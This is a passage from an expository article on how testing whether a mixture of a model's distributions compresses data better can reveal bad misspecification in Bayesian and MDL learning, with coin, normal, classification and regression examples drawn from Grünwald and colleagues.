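# Detecting a wrong statistical model by testing whether a mixture compresses the data better

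## What do code length, mixing and a wrong model mean?

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions proposed as possible descriptions of some data. The model is wrong, or misspecified, when the distribution that generated the data is not in the set. Analysts very often use models they know to be wrong, often with good results, so they need a way to tell when the error matters. One way is to measure how many bits it takes to encode the data using the learning method's leading distribution, which is the one it currently ranks highest. If averaging this distribution with another one markedly reduces the number of bits, something may be wrong with the model. In *Safe Learning* (2011), Peter Grünwald, of the research institute CWI in Amsterdam, built a test of this kind into two families of learning methods, Bayesian inference and minimum description length (MDL) learning. MDL learning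 selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data.

### Code length

A code is a rule for writing each possible data set as a string of 0s and 1s from which a reader can recover the data exactly. The code length of data z under a distribution p is

−log p(z),

so probable data get short descriptions and improbable data get long ones. A logarithm to base 2 gives the length in bits. The natural logarithm gives it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains, the correspondence runs both ways. For every distribution on a countable set there is a code with these lengths, rounded up to whole bits, and the lengths of any usable code define probabilities that add up to at most 1. The rounding adds at most one bit to the description of a whole data set, so MDL theory ignores it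 and works with the lengths alone. For measurements on a continuous scale a probability density takes the place of the probability.

Under a fair coin, the four tosses 0, 0, 0, 1 have probability 1/16 and a code length of 4 bits, one per toss. Under a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/4, each 0 takes log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and the 1 takes 2 bits, for a total of 3.25 bits. Under a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4, the same sequence takes 6.42 bits.

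Which code is shortest on average depends on where the data come from. If the data follow a distribution P, then no code has a smaller expected length than the one that corresponds to P itself. The expected excess of any other distribution q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of q from P:

D(P‖q) = E(−log q(Z)) − E(−log P(Z)),

where both expectations refer to data Z drawn from P. The first term is the cross-entropy and the second the entropy of P, which Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, describe as the ultimate limit of lossless compression for a known distribution. The divergence is zero when q equals P and positive otherwise. If somebody tosses a fair coin and encodes the results with the code for the 1/4 coin, the expected cost per toss is (2 + 0.415)/2 = 1.208 bits where 1 bit would do. The divergence is therefore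 0.208 bits. By the law of large numbers the excess really does pile up at about this rate, and after 1,000 tosses it comes to roughly 208 bits.

### Models, priors and the two-part code

The set of all coins, one for each probability θ of landing 1, is a model. So is the much smaller set that contains only the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin. A Bayesian adds a prior W, a distribution over the elements of the model that fixes how much weight each one has before any data arrive. After n observations, written zⁿ, the weights change in proportion to the probability that each element gave the data:

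W(θ | zⁿ) = W(θ) p(zⁿ | θ) / p(zⁿ), where p(zⁿ) = Σ W(θ) p(zⁿ | θ).

The new weights form the posterior distribution, and the average p(zⁿ) in the denominator is the Bayesian marginal likelihood. (For a continuous set of elements, the sum becomes an integral.) The Bayesian predictive distribution for the next observation is the average of the elements' forecasts, weighted by the posterior weights.

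In the two-coin model with a prior of one half on each coin, the tosses 0, 0, 0, 1 have probability 27/256 under the 1/4 coin and 3/256 under the 3/4 coin. The posterior weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the predictive probability of a 1 on the fifth toss is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30. Neither coin has that probability, so a predictive distribution can lie outside the model used to compute it.

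Sometimes the analyst wants a single element rather than an average. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice is the element with the largest posterior weight, here the 1/4 coin. MDL reaches the same kind of choice from the side of coding. In its oldest form, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the description has two parts, first the hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of the hypothesis, and the learner picks the H that minimises

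L(H) + L(D | H).

The second part is the code length −log p(D | H). The first part is the length of a code for hypotheses, which corresponds to a prior W with L(H) = −log W(H). Minimising the sum is then equivalent to maximising W(H) p(D | H), which is the MAP rule. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) define a broader class of MDL estimators whose weight functions need not be priors. These estimators coincide with MAP whenever the weight function is a probability density.

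Without the first part, the rule would overfit, because the hypothesis "exactly this sequence, with certainty" encodes the data in zero bits. Stating that hypothesis, however, requires writing out the whole sequence. Simple hypotheses take few bits to state. Grünwald's tutorial uses a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s, and elsewhere a model of nine coins with θ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one of the nine coins takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the 0.2 coin, the 10,000 digits then take about 7,219 bits instead of 10,000, so naming the coin adds very little to the total.

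A Bayesian can encode the data directly with the marginal likelihood, without first naming a distribution. The resulting code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because the marginal likelihood is a sum of nonnegative terms and the two-part code uses only the largest of them. For the data 0, 0, 0, 1 in the two-coin model, the two-part code takes 1 + 3.25 = 4.25 bits, while the code based on the marginal likelihood, which is 15/256, takes 4.09 bits.

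### When no element is true

Suppose the coin lands 1 with probability 0.4, and the analyst has only the two-coin model. The model is misspecified because neither of its elements is the true distribution. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.078 bits per toss for the 1/4 coin and 0.395 for the 3/4 coin. The element with the smallest divergence, here the 1/4 coin, is called the best-in-model distribution. It gives the shortest code of any element in the long run, and over 1,000 tosses its code is about 317 bits shorter than that of the 3/4 coin. A learning method that uses this model cannot find the truth, but one can still hope that it will find the best-in-model distribution, or predict about as well as that distribution does.

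Adding more coins would fix this example, but not every example. If each toss tends to repeat the one before, no coin with independent tosses is the true source, whatever its bias. The best-in-model coin has a θ equal to the long-run frequency of 1s, but it doesn't capture the dependence between tosses.

In the Bayesian reading, a prior's weights are degrees of belief. Because the prior puts probability 1 on the model as a whole, an analyst who knows the model is wrong is still supposed to be certain that it is true. Grünwald points out that this problem does not arise in MDL, where the prior is only a device for getting short codes. However, Grünwald and Roos report that both MDL and Bayesian methods, without modification, can behave suboptimally when every model under consideration is wrong. The danger is greatest under what this report calls bad misspecification, where some mixture of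 the model's elements is closer to the truth than any single element.

### Two ways of mixing

The word "mixture" covers two constructions with very different properties. Let p and p′ be two distributions for a single observation, extended to n independent observations by multiplication, and let λ be a weight between 0 and 1. The outcome-level mixture averages afresh for each observation and then multiplies:

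∏ᵢ ((1−λ) p(zᵢ) + λ p′(zᵢ)), for i = 1, …, n.

The sequence-level mixture multiplies first, and averages the probabilities of the whole sequence once:

(1−λ) p(zⁿ) + λ p′(zⁿ).

The Bayesian marginal likelihood is a sequence-level mixture with the prior as its weights. The table compares the two constructions for the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin, with λ = 1/2, on two sequences of four tosses.

| Distribution | Tosses 0, 0, 0, 1 | Tosses 1, 0, 1, 0 |
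|---|---|---|
| p: lands 1 with probability 1/4 | 27/256 (3.25 bits) | 9/256 (4.83 bits) |
| p′: lands 1 with probability 3/4 | 3/256 (6.42 bits) | 9/256 (4.83 bits) |
| Outcome-level mixture | 16/256 (4.00 bits) | 16/256 (4.00 bits) |
| Sequence-level mixture | 15/256 (4.09 bits) | 9/256 (4.83 bits) |

The outcome-level mixture averages the two coins toss by toss, which produces a fair coin. This gives 1, 0, 1, 0 a shorter code than either biased coin does, because the sequence is balanced. The mixture gain is the code length saved by replacing the leading distribution with a mixture that contains it. If p is the leading distribution, the gain is 0.83 bits on 1, 0, 1, 0. On 0, 0, 0, 1 it is −0.75 bits, because p alone already fits well.

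The sequence-level mixture cannot beat both of its parts on any data, as the outcome-level mixture does in the right-hand column. The probability it gives a sequence is a weighted average of the probabilities its two parts give, and an average of two numbers is never larger than the larger of them. That probability is also at least (1−λ) p(zⁿ), so the mixture's code is at most −log(1−λ) longer than that of p, however long the sequence. For λ = 1/2 this is a single bit. The outcome-level mixture averages at each observation instead, so it can lose up to −log(1−λ) on every one, but its gain can also grow in proportion to n.

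The two mixtures also differ in their forecasts. The sequence-level mixture starts with equal weights on the two coins and updates them by Bayes' rule after each toss. After a first toss of 1, the 3/4 coin has weight 3/4, and the forecast probability of another 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/8. The next toss is a 0, which had a forecast probability of only 3/8, and the weights return to one half each. The same thing happens on the third and fourth tosses, and the product 1/2 × 3/8 × 1/2 × 3/8 is the 9/256 in the table. The outcome-level mixture keeps its weights at one half throughout. Bayesian updating shifts weight toward the single element that best explains all the data, so it uses extra bits on a sequence that is better predicted by a fixed mix of the two.

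### Where the idea comes from

The test draws on two older ideas. The first comes from the theory of algorithmic randomness, which grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence and then halts. A sequence is random in this theory if no program much shorter than the sequence prints it. Grünwald gives the counting argument that turns this into a test. There are 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n but far fewer short descriptions, so any code can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences by more than k bits. If a fair coin produced the data, the probability of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because someone who has seen the data can always design a code that describes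 it with the single digit 1.

The same reasoning applies to hypotheses other than the fair coin. Kolmogorov looked for a distribution that captures all the structure in the data, so that what remains is indistinguishable from noise. If a description from outside the model is much shorter than −log p(z), then p has missed some structure. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a practical test can only use a limited set of rival codes, such as mixtures of the model's own elements.

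The second idea comes from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which he announced a 30 percent chance of rain. Dawid proved that a Bayesian who forecasts day by day must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any subset of days, as long as the decision to include a day uses only what he knew the day before. Yet real forecasters do turn out to be miscalibrated, and the Bayesian's own distribution gives long-run miscalibration probability zero. Dawid concluded that the forecaster should treat this distribution as tentatively as he would treat an outside forecasting system. The forecaster should choose in advance some event of near-zero probability, such as poor calibration over a long record, and doubt the distribution if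 the event occurs. Dawid noted that this is close to classical hypothesis testing, and conceded that revising the distribution in this way is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

The errors such a check can find depend on which days are selected. In Dawid's example, the forecaster assumes that coin tosses are independent and puts a uniform prior on the coin's bias, so after r 1s in n tosses he gives the next toss a probability of (r+1)/(n+2) of being a 1. These forecasts follow the overall frequency of 1s, so they look calibrated over the whole record even if the tosses depend on one another. Checking only the tosses that come straight after a 1 reveals the dependence. Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any forecaster, a true distribution under which his forecasts are miscalibrated.

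In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that calibration is a property of infinite sequences, and asked which finite record should change a forecaster's mind. One answer uses code lengths. Suppose that each day a forecaster states the median of his distribution for the next day's maximum temperature. Under his distribution, whether the temperature exceeds the median each day is an independent toss of a fair coin, so recording 100 days takes 100 bits. If the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of them, a code fixed in advance for a coin with θ = 0.8 takes about 72 bits. By the counting argument, a saving of about 28 bits has a probability of less than one in a million under the forecaster's own distribution.

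## Why can a mixture of two wrong distributions beat both?

If the components of an outcome-level mixture err in opposite directions, their average can be closer to the truth than any of them. A model with only two coins shows this.

### A coin between two coins

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The analyst's model contains only a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.1 and a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. The KL divergence of the 0.1 coin from the truth is

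0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311 nats per toss,

and the same calculation gives 0.751 nats for the 0.9 coin. The 0.1 coin is therefore the best-in-model distribution.

The outcome-level mixture with weight λ on the 0.9 coin and 1−λ on the 0.1 coin is itself a coin, which lands 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8λ. At λ = 0.375 this probability is 0.4, so the mixture equals the truth and its divergence is zero. Replacing the 0.1 coin with this mixture saves 0.311 nats a toss on average, or about 311 nats over 1,000 tosses.

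The mixture compresses the data better than the 0.1 coin because it encodes the 1s in fewer nats. Under the 0.1 coin, each 1 takes 2.303 nats and each 0 takes 0.105. Under the mixture, each 1 takes 0.916 nats and each 0 takes 0.511. Each 1 therefore takes 1.386 fewer nats, and each 0 takes 0.405 more. Since 40 percent of the tosses are 1s, the mixture saves an average of 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311 nats per toss. The 0.9 coin alone encodes each 1 in even fewer nats, but it takes 2.303 nats for each 0, and most of the tosses are 0s.

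| Weight λ on the 0.9 coin | Mixture's probability of a 1 | Divergence from the truth (nats) | Expected gain over the 0.1 coin (nats per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.132 | 0.179 |
| 0.375 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.751 | −0.439 |

The analyst doesn't need to know the right weight to see a gain. Any weight between 0 and about 0.83 gives a shorter code on average than the 0.1 coin does, and an even mixture achieves most of the possible saving.

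### Benign and bad misspecification

A model is convex if it contains every outcome-level mixture of its elements. The two-coin model is not convex, because it contains only the coins at 0.1 and 0.9, and their mixtures include all the coins in between. The set of all mixtures of a model's elements is the model's convex hull. If we picture distributions as points in space, the mixtures of two distributions form the straight line between them. When a model has a gap or a bend in it, some of these lines run outside the model, and the true distribution may be closer to one of them than to any point in the model.

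Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this picture to distinguish two kinds of misspecification. Misspecification is bad if the smallest KL divergence from the truth is lower over the model's convex hull than over the model itself, and benign if the two are equal. A convex model can only have the benign kind because it is its own convex hull.

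The set of all coins, with every θ from 0 to 1, is a convex model because every mixture of independent coins is another independent coin. For example, mixing coins with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.6 in equal parts gives a coin with θ = 0.4, which the model already contains. Mixing therefore cannot reveal anything wrong with this model, even when the tosses depend on one another.

Whether misspecification is bad also depends on the true distribution. Suppose the model still contains the 0.1 and 0.9 coins, but the true probability of a 1 is 0.05. The 0.1 coin is still the best element, with a divergence of 0.017 nats. Putting any weight on the 0.9 coin moves the mixture further from the truth, so the misspecification is benign.

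A model can be badly wrong in other respects and still be benign, because the word "benign" describes only what mixing can achieve. In *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, Grünwald and Mehta (2016) consider a source that always produces the same number, for example 4, modeled with Poisson distributions, a standard family for counts. The best Poisson distribution has mean 4 and gives 4 a probability of 0.195, so its code wastes 1.63 nats on every observation, over five times the waste in the coin example. Mixing still can't shorten the code, because every other Poisson distribution gives 4 a lower probability.

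In a convex model, the closest element, if there is one, is unique as far as the data can show, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) point out in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Because −log is strictly convex, an even mixture of two different distributions has a smaller divergence from the truth than the average of their divergences. If two elements tied for closest, their even mixture would therefore be closer than both. So a tie between different elements is always a sign of bad misspecification. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are at most −1 or at least 1, when the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The elements with means −1 and 1 tie for closest to the truth, each with a divergence of 0.5 nats. Their even mixture has a divergence of about 0.125 nats, a quarter of that. It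 still doesn't equal the truth, unlike the best mixture of the two coins.

### When does some mixture help?

Checking every possible mixture would be a hopeless way to decide whether misspecification is bad. Fortunately, it is enough to compare the best-in-model distribution with each other element, one at a time. Let p be the best-in-model distribution, let p′ be another element of the model, and write E* for an expectation under the true distribution. If a mixture puts weight λ on p′, its expected gain over p for one observation Z is

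G(λ) = E*[log(((1−λ) p(Z) + λ p′(Z)) / p(Z))] = E*[log(1 + λ(r − 1))], where r = p′(Z)/p(Z).

For each fixed value of r, the logarithm on the right is a concave function of λ, which means that its slope never increases. An average of concave functions is concave, so G is concave too. It starts at G(0) = 0. The derivative of log(1 + λ(r − 1)) at λ = 0 is r − 1, and taking the expectation gives the slope of the gain at its starting point:

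G′(0) = E*[p′(Z)/p(Z)] − 1.

In the coin example, the ratio p′/p is 9 for a 1 and 1/9 for a 0. Its expectation is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 3.67, so the slope is 2.67. A weight of 0.01 on the 0.9 coin should save about 0.027 nats a toss, and the exact saving is 0.025. If the true probability is 0.05, the expected ratio is 0.56 and the slope is negative. A concave curve that starts by falling keeps falling, so no weight on the 0.9 coin can help.

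The general criterion is that no mixture of the model's elements improves on p exactly when

E*[p′(Z)/p(Z)] ≤ 1 for every p′ in the model.

Suppose first that the inequality fails for some p′. The slope of the gain is then positive, so a sufficiently small weight on p′ gives a mixture that is closer to the truth than p is. For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds for every p′, and let q be any mixture, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The expected ratio E*[q(Z)/p(Z)] is the average of the elements' expected ratios with these same weights, so it is at most 1 as well. By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the expectation. Hence

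E*[log(q(Z)/p(Z))] ≤ log E*[q(Z)/p(Z)] ≤ log 1 = 0,

and q gains nothing on average.

This argument also explains why a test needs to mix only two distributions at a time. If a mixture of any number of components improves on p, then some mixture of p with one other element also does. But the gain from two components may be much smaller than the best possible gain. *Mixture Density Estimation* (Li and Barron, 1999) shows that a mixture of k components fitted by maximum likelihood comes within order 1/k of the highest log-likelihood any mixture can achieve.

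For convex models, Kleijn and van der Vaart prove the inequality directly. Every mixture of p and p′ belongs to the model, and p is the closest element, so the gain can't be positive at any λ. Its slope at zero therefore can't be positive, so the expected ratio is at most 1. Their proof also justifies taking the derivative inside the expectation, which needs care because the ratio may be unbounded.

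The result for convex models is older than this proof. Grünwald and Mehta credit it to Jonathan Li's work of 1999, the year of his Yale thesis. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Qiang (Jonathan) Li's thesis as *Estimation of Mixture Models*, with Andrew Barron as adviser. Grünwald and Mehta add that the inequality had appeared, often implicitly, in several studies of how fast density estimates converge, including a 1991 paper by Barron and Thomas Cover. They call this inequality the "central condition" with η = 1. Raising the ratio to a smaller power η gives a weaker condition, which underlies the critical learning rate.

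If p is the true distribution and p and p′ allow the same outcomes, the two sides of the inequality are equal, because E*[p′(Z)/p(Z)] is the sum of p(z) × p′(z)/p(z) over those outcomes, which is 1. So as the weight on p′ increases from zero, the gain from mixing starts out flat and then falls.

All of this assumes that p is the best element. If the learner's leading distribution is some other element, mixing can help even when the model is correct. Suppose the 0.1 coin is the true coin but the learner currently ranks the 0.9 coin first. The expected ratio of the probability under the 0.1 coin to the probability under the 0.9 coin is 0.1 × 1/9 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.11, so mixing in some of the 0.1 coin helps a great deal, but only because the learner has picked the wrong coin.

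### Normal distributions with the wrong spread

A mixture of normal distributions with different means is more spread out than its components. One would expect it to help when the data are more spread out than the model allows, and the criterion confirms this. Let the model contain all normal distributions with a fixed variance s², and let the truth be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The best element has mean 0. For the element with mean δ, the expected ratio is

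E*[p′(Z)/p(Z)] = exp((δ²/2s²) × (σ²/s² − 1)).

This is at most 1 for every δ exactly when σ² ≤ s². Grünwald and Mehta prove this as part of a more general result on the central condition. So the same non-convex model can have either kind of misspecification, depending on whether its variance is too small or too large.

When the model's variance is s² = 1 and the true variance is σ² = 4, the best element has a divergence of 0.807 nats. Mixing the elements, with their means weighted by a normal distribution of variance 3, reproduces the truth exactly and reduces the divergence to zero. When s² = 1 and σ² = 1/4, the best element has a divergence of 0.318 nats, and no mixture can reduce it because mixing only adds spread.

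The slope is a poor guide to the size of the gain. With σ² = 4, the slope for the element with mean 3 is about 730,000, but the gain cannot exceed 0.807 nats because divergence is never negative. The slope is so steep because of rare observations far from 0, which p′ makes vastly more probable than p does.

Grünwald and Mehta show that for a wider class of models, the one-parameter exponential families, the misspecification is bad whenever the true variance exceeds the variance of the best element, under mild conditions on the range of parameters. This happens, for example, when counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the true variance is smaller, their result only rules out a gain from mixing in elements close to the best one.

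### Why linear regression is not convex

In linear regression, the set of coefficients is convex, but the set of probability densities is not. In the simplest case, y equals βx plus normal noise with a fixed variance, say 1. The average of two coefficients β is another coefficient. But the code length depends on the probability density that the model assigns to y at each x, and averaging two densities is different from averaging their coefficients.

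Averaging the coefficients of the lines with slopes −2 and 2 gives a flat line with noise variance 1 at every x. An even mixture of the two lines' densities is also centred on the flat line, but its variance is 1 + 4x². The mixture is a normal distribution at x = 0, where the lines meet, but at x = 1 it has two peaks, near −2 and 2. No element of the model has two peaks or a variance that changes with x, so the mixture lies outside the model. Grünwald and van Ommen say that regression is not convex in its conditional densities because of this two-peaked shape. The mixture stays outside the model even if the noise variance is a free parameter, since each element still has the same variance at every x.

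The mixture can therefore be closer to the truth when the real noise varies with x. Suppose x is 0 half the time and −1 or 1 a quarter of the time each, and that y has mean 0 everywhere, with variance 1 at x = 0 and variance 2 at x = −1 and x = 1. The best single line is flat. The expected ratio of the density under a line with slope b to the density under the flat line is 1 at x = 0 and exp(b²/2) at x = −1 and x = 1, so the overall average is ½ + ½ exp(b²/2). This is greater than 1 for every nonzero b, so the misspecification is bad. Weighting the slopes by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a mixture that matches the truth at all three points and saves 0.077 nats per observation compared with the flat line.

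Mixing does not improve the predicted mean in this example. At each x, any mixture of lines has the same mean as the line with the average slope, which is already in the model. Since the flat line is the true regression line, the mixture compresses the data better only because it describes the noise better. Grünwald and van Ommen built their regression experiment around this kind of noise, which changes with x while the true regression line stays in the model.

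## What happens to Bayesian and MDL learning when a mixture does better?

Even when an outcome-level mixture beats every element of a model, Bayesian updating often puts nearly all its weight on a single element. Grünwald and van Ommen give an example in which the true coin is fair, but the model contains only two coins, which land 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The two are equally far from the truth, and mixing them equally gives the fair coin. Each toss shifts the log odds by 2 bits, toward the 0.8 coin if it lands 1 and toward the 0.2 coin if it lands 0. In 100 tosses, the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by 10 or more about 37 percent of the time. A learner who began with equal weights then has odds of at least a million to one for one coin over the other, although neither is better. Yang conjectured in 2007 that an effect of this kind explains the overconfident posteriors that biologists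 get when they reconstruct evolutionary trees.

When the two coins are equally bad, this confidence does little harm. But in a model with many elements, it can fall by chance on an element that is much worse than the best one.

### A classifier that wins by chance

A classifier predicts a label, 0 or 1, from the features of a case, and its error rate is the proportion of cases it gets wrong. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that Bayesian and MDL learning can fail to find the classifier with the lowest error rate in a set, no matter how much data they have.

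Code lengths require probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford first turned each classifier into a family of distributions. In these distributions, the label differs from the classifier's prediction with a fixed probability θ, whatever the features are. If a classifier errs on a fraction e of m cases and θ equals e, the labels take m × H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e).

The conversion looks harmless because fewer errors mean a shorter code as long as e is below one half. Grünwald and Langford described the problem to three Bayesians, and all three proposed converting the classifiers this way.

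The proof uses an infinite list of classifiers, each of which copies one binary feature. In one version, the first classifier errs at random on 20 percent of cases and is the best in the list. For all the others, 60 percent of cases are hard and 40 percent are easy. They all get the easy cases right, but on a hard case each is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so each has an error rate of 30 percent.

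Among 1,000 cases, about 600 are hard. The probability that a given inferior classifier gets all 600 right is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list of such classifiers is infinite, and one of the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so will probably have made no errors. Specifying that classifier takes about 600 bits, and encoding the labels with it takes no additional bits.

| | Best classifier | Classifier with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
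| Bits to name the classifier | a few | about 600 |
| Bits for the 1,000 labels | about 722 | 0 |
| Error rate on new cases | 20 percent | 30 percent |

Two-part MDL and the MAP rule therefore both pick the classifier with no errors so far. As more data arrive, this classifier starts to make errors, but by then another from further down the list has replaced it. The learner keeps changing its choice and never settles on the best classifier.

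The general theorem allows the lowest error rate in the list, μ, to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. For any μ′ from μ up to H(μ)/2, there is a source for which MAP and MDL choose classifiers with error rate μ′, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. If μ is 0.2, μ′ can be as high as about 0.36. The best classifier can have any prior probability below 1. The prior on the rest of the list must fall off slowly enough that naming the kth classifier takes about log₂ k bits. If it takes d times as many bits, the limit on μ′ drops to H(μ)/(2d).

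The failure happens because the misspecification is bad, meaning that a mixture of classifiers compresses the labels better than the best single classifier. An outcome-level mixture of many inferior classifiers, each with a θ close to 0, does this. On an easy case they all agree, and the mixture gives the true label a probability close to 1. On a hard case about half of them predict each label, so the mixture gives the true label a probability of about 1/2, and encoding it takes about one bit. The mixture therefore takes about 0.6 bits per label, compared with 0.722 for the best classifier. In general it takes about 2μ′ bits per label, so the theorem's condition that μ′ is below H(μ)/2 is also the condition for this mixture to beat the best classifier.

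The bits needed to name a hypothesis normally protect a learner from such accidents. If the best-in-model distribution were true, a given rival would save 722 bits with probability at most 2⁻⁷²². A learner would have to search about 2⁷²² rivals to find one that did, and naming it would take about 722 bits, which cancels the saving. This protection also holds under benign misspecification, where the expected probability ratios are still at most 1, but it can fail under bad misspecification. In the example, a rival saves 722 bits with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so naming one that does takes only about 600 bits.

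Full Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts of all the classifiers, but their errors need not cancel out. To show this, Grünwald and Langford changed the source so that the inferior classifiers sometimes all err together. With μ at 0.2, every classifier, including the best one, has an even chance of being right on the 40 percent of cases that are hard. On the easy cases, the best classifier is always right, but a fraction of these cases mislead all the others. Averaging cannot correct these shared errors when nearly all the posterior weight is on the classifiers that make them. For this source, Grünwald and Langford prove that the Bayesian error rate can come close to 0.259, a smaller loss than the 0.36 they prove for MAP and MDL. They suspect, but have not proved, that full Bayes can do as badly as MAP and MDL.

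The data and the prior do contain enough information to find the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford show this with a rule based on a bound that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. The rule picks the classifier c that minimises

e(c) + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m),

where e(c) is the fraction of errors in the data and P(c) is the prior probability. In the example, the sum for the classifier with no errors is about 0 + 0.46. For the best classifier, with a prior probability of one half, it is about 0.20 + 0.06. This rule does converge to the lowest error rate in the set.

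Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their source was unnatural, and they agreed that nobody is likely to meet it in practice. Still, the model doesn't have to be very wrong for Bayesian learning to fail. For any positive KL divergence, however small, they can construct a source that causes the failure at that distance from the best distribution in the model. If the divergence is exactly zero, the failure disappears, because the posterior concentrates on the truth when the truth is one of countably many hypotheses, as Joseph Doob proved in 1949.

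### Half the points on the regression line

Grünwald and Langford conjectured that regression would show the same problem in a milder form. Grünwald and van Ommen looked for it in simulations with the standard linear model. The model predicts y from a constant and the first p of a list of predictors, plus normal noise with constant but unknown variance. The number of relevant predictors is unknown, so the learner puts a prior on p, from 0 to a maximum of 50 or 100, and standard priors on the coefficients and the variance.

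In the control experiment, the model was correct. The predictors were independent normal variables, and y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. In the main experiment, each point had a probability of 1/2 of having all its predictors and y equal to 0. The other points followed the same regression function as in the control, but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the noise variance averaged over all points was 1/40 in both experiments.

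The points at zero look helpful and are the opposite of outliers, because they lie exactly on the regression line that the learner should find. The best-in-model distribution is also the same in both experiments. It has the four correct coefficients, which give the best possible predictions of y, and a variance of 1/40, which equals the average squared error of those predictions.

When the model was correct, standard Bayes predicted accurately, found the right number of predictors, and estimated the size of its errors correctly. Raising the maximum from 50 to 100 predictors made almost no difference. With half the points at zero, its squared error was around three times that of the best distribution in the model until about 100 observations. The posterior put most of its mass on submodels with far too many predictors, and the forecasts were overconfident. Standard Bayes eventually recovered,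 but it needed many more observations with a maximum of 100 predictors than with 50.

Grünwald and van Ommen found the same pattern when they replaced the independent predictors with powers of a single variable. The true regression function was zero everywhere, so the best submodel had no predictors, but after 50 observations the submodel with the highest posterior probability had about 50. The model is correct for the points away from zero. When they gave the learner only those points, leaving out the noiseless half of the data, it performed very well and predicted much better than it had with all the data.

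The failure does not depend on the details of the prior over submodels, since a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results. It was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise. One published prior for the coefficients protected the learner when half the points were easy, but it failed badly when somewhat more of them were. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also helped. The usual alternatives to Bayesian methods for choosing the number of predictors, including the information criteria AIC and BIC and several forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. Lowering the learning rate largely removed the damage.

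### Barron's bound and hypercompression

These results seem to contradict a bound that Andrew Barron published in 1998, which limits how much worse the Bayesian predictive distribution can be than the best distribution in the model. Suppose the learner predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and its loss is the code length of what it observes, also called the log loss. The losses sum to −log p(zⁿ), the code length of the whole sequence under the Bayesian marginal likelihood. As with any sequence-level mixture, this sum exceeds the total for an element θ of the model by at most −log W(θ), where W is the prior.

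In regression the coefficients are continuous, so no single element has a positive weight. The excess then grows to about (k/2) ln n nats plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest submodel that contains the best element. In the main experiment k is 6, for the constant, four coefficients and the variance. After 100 observations this term is about 14 nats, or 0.14 nats per observation. In terms of KL divergence, Barron's bound is

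E*[Σᵢ (D(P*‖P̄ᵢ) − D(P*‖P̃))] ≤ a term that grows only like ln n.

P* is the true distribution, P̃ is the best distribution in the model, and P̄ᵢ is the predictive distribution for observation i. The bound holds even if the model is wrong.

For a single element of the regression model, a low log loss guarantees a low squared error. If an element has noise variance σ² and its predictions have an expected squared error R, its expected log loss is

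R/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

In the experiment, the predictive distribution had a log loss close to the best in the model, but its squared error was three times the best. This is surprising because, for any given σ², a smaller R gives a smaller log loss, and the element with the smallest log loss also has the smallest R.

There is no contradiction, because the formula applies only to elements of the model, and the predictive distribution is an average of elements. If the misspecification is bad, this average can be closer to the truth than P̃ is, even though every element that contributes to it is much further away. Many terms in Barron's sum are then negative, and the bound holds even though the posterior has not concentrated on the best element.

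Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the Bayesian predictive distribution encodes the data in fewer bits than the best distribution in the model. In one simulated run, its total code length was more than 30 nats shorter after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, an advantage that large would have probability below e⁻³⁰.

The same run also shows how poorly the individual elements predicted. If the learner draws one element at random from the posterior before each observation and predicts with it alone, instead of averaging, its log loss is far higher than that of the best-in-model distribution until about 100 observations. After that, the loss falls almost to the level of the averaged forecasts, and the hypercompression stops.

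### How a forecast gains on half the points and loses on the rest

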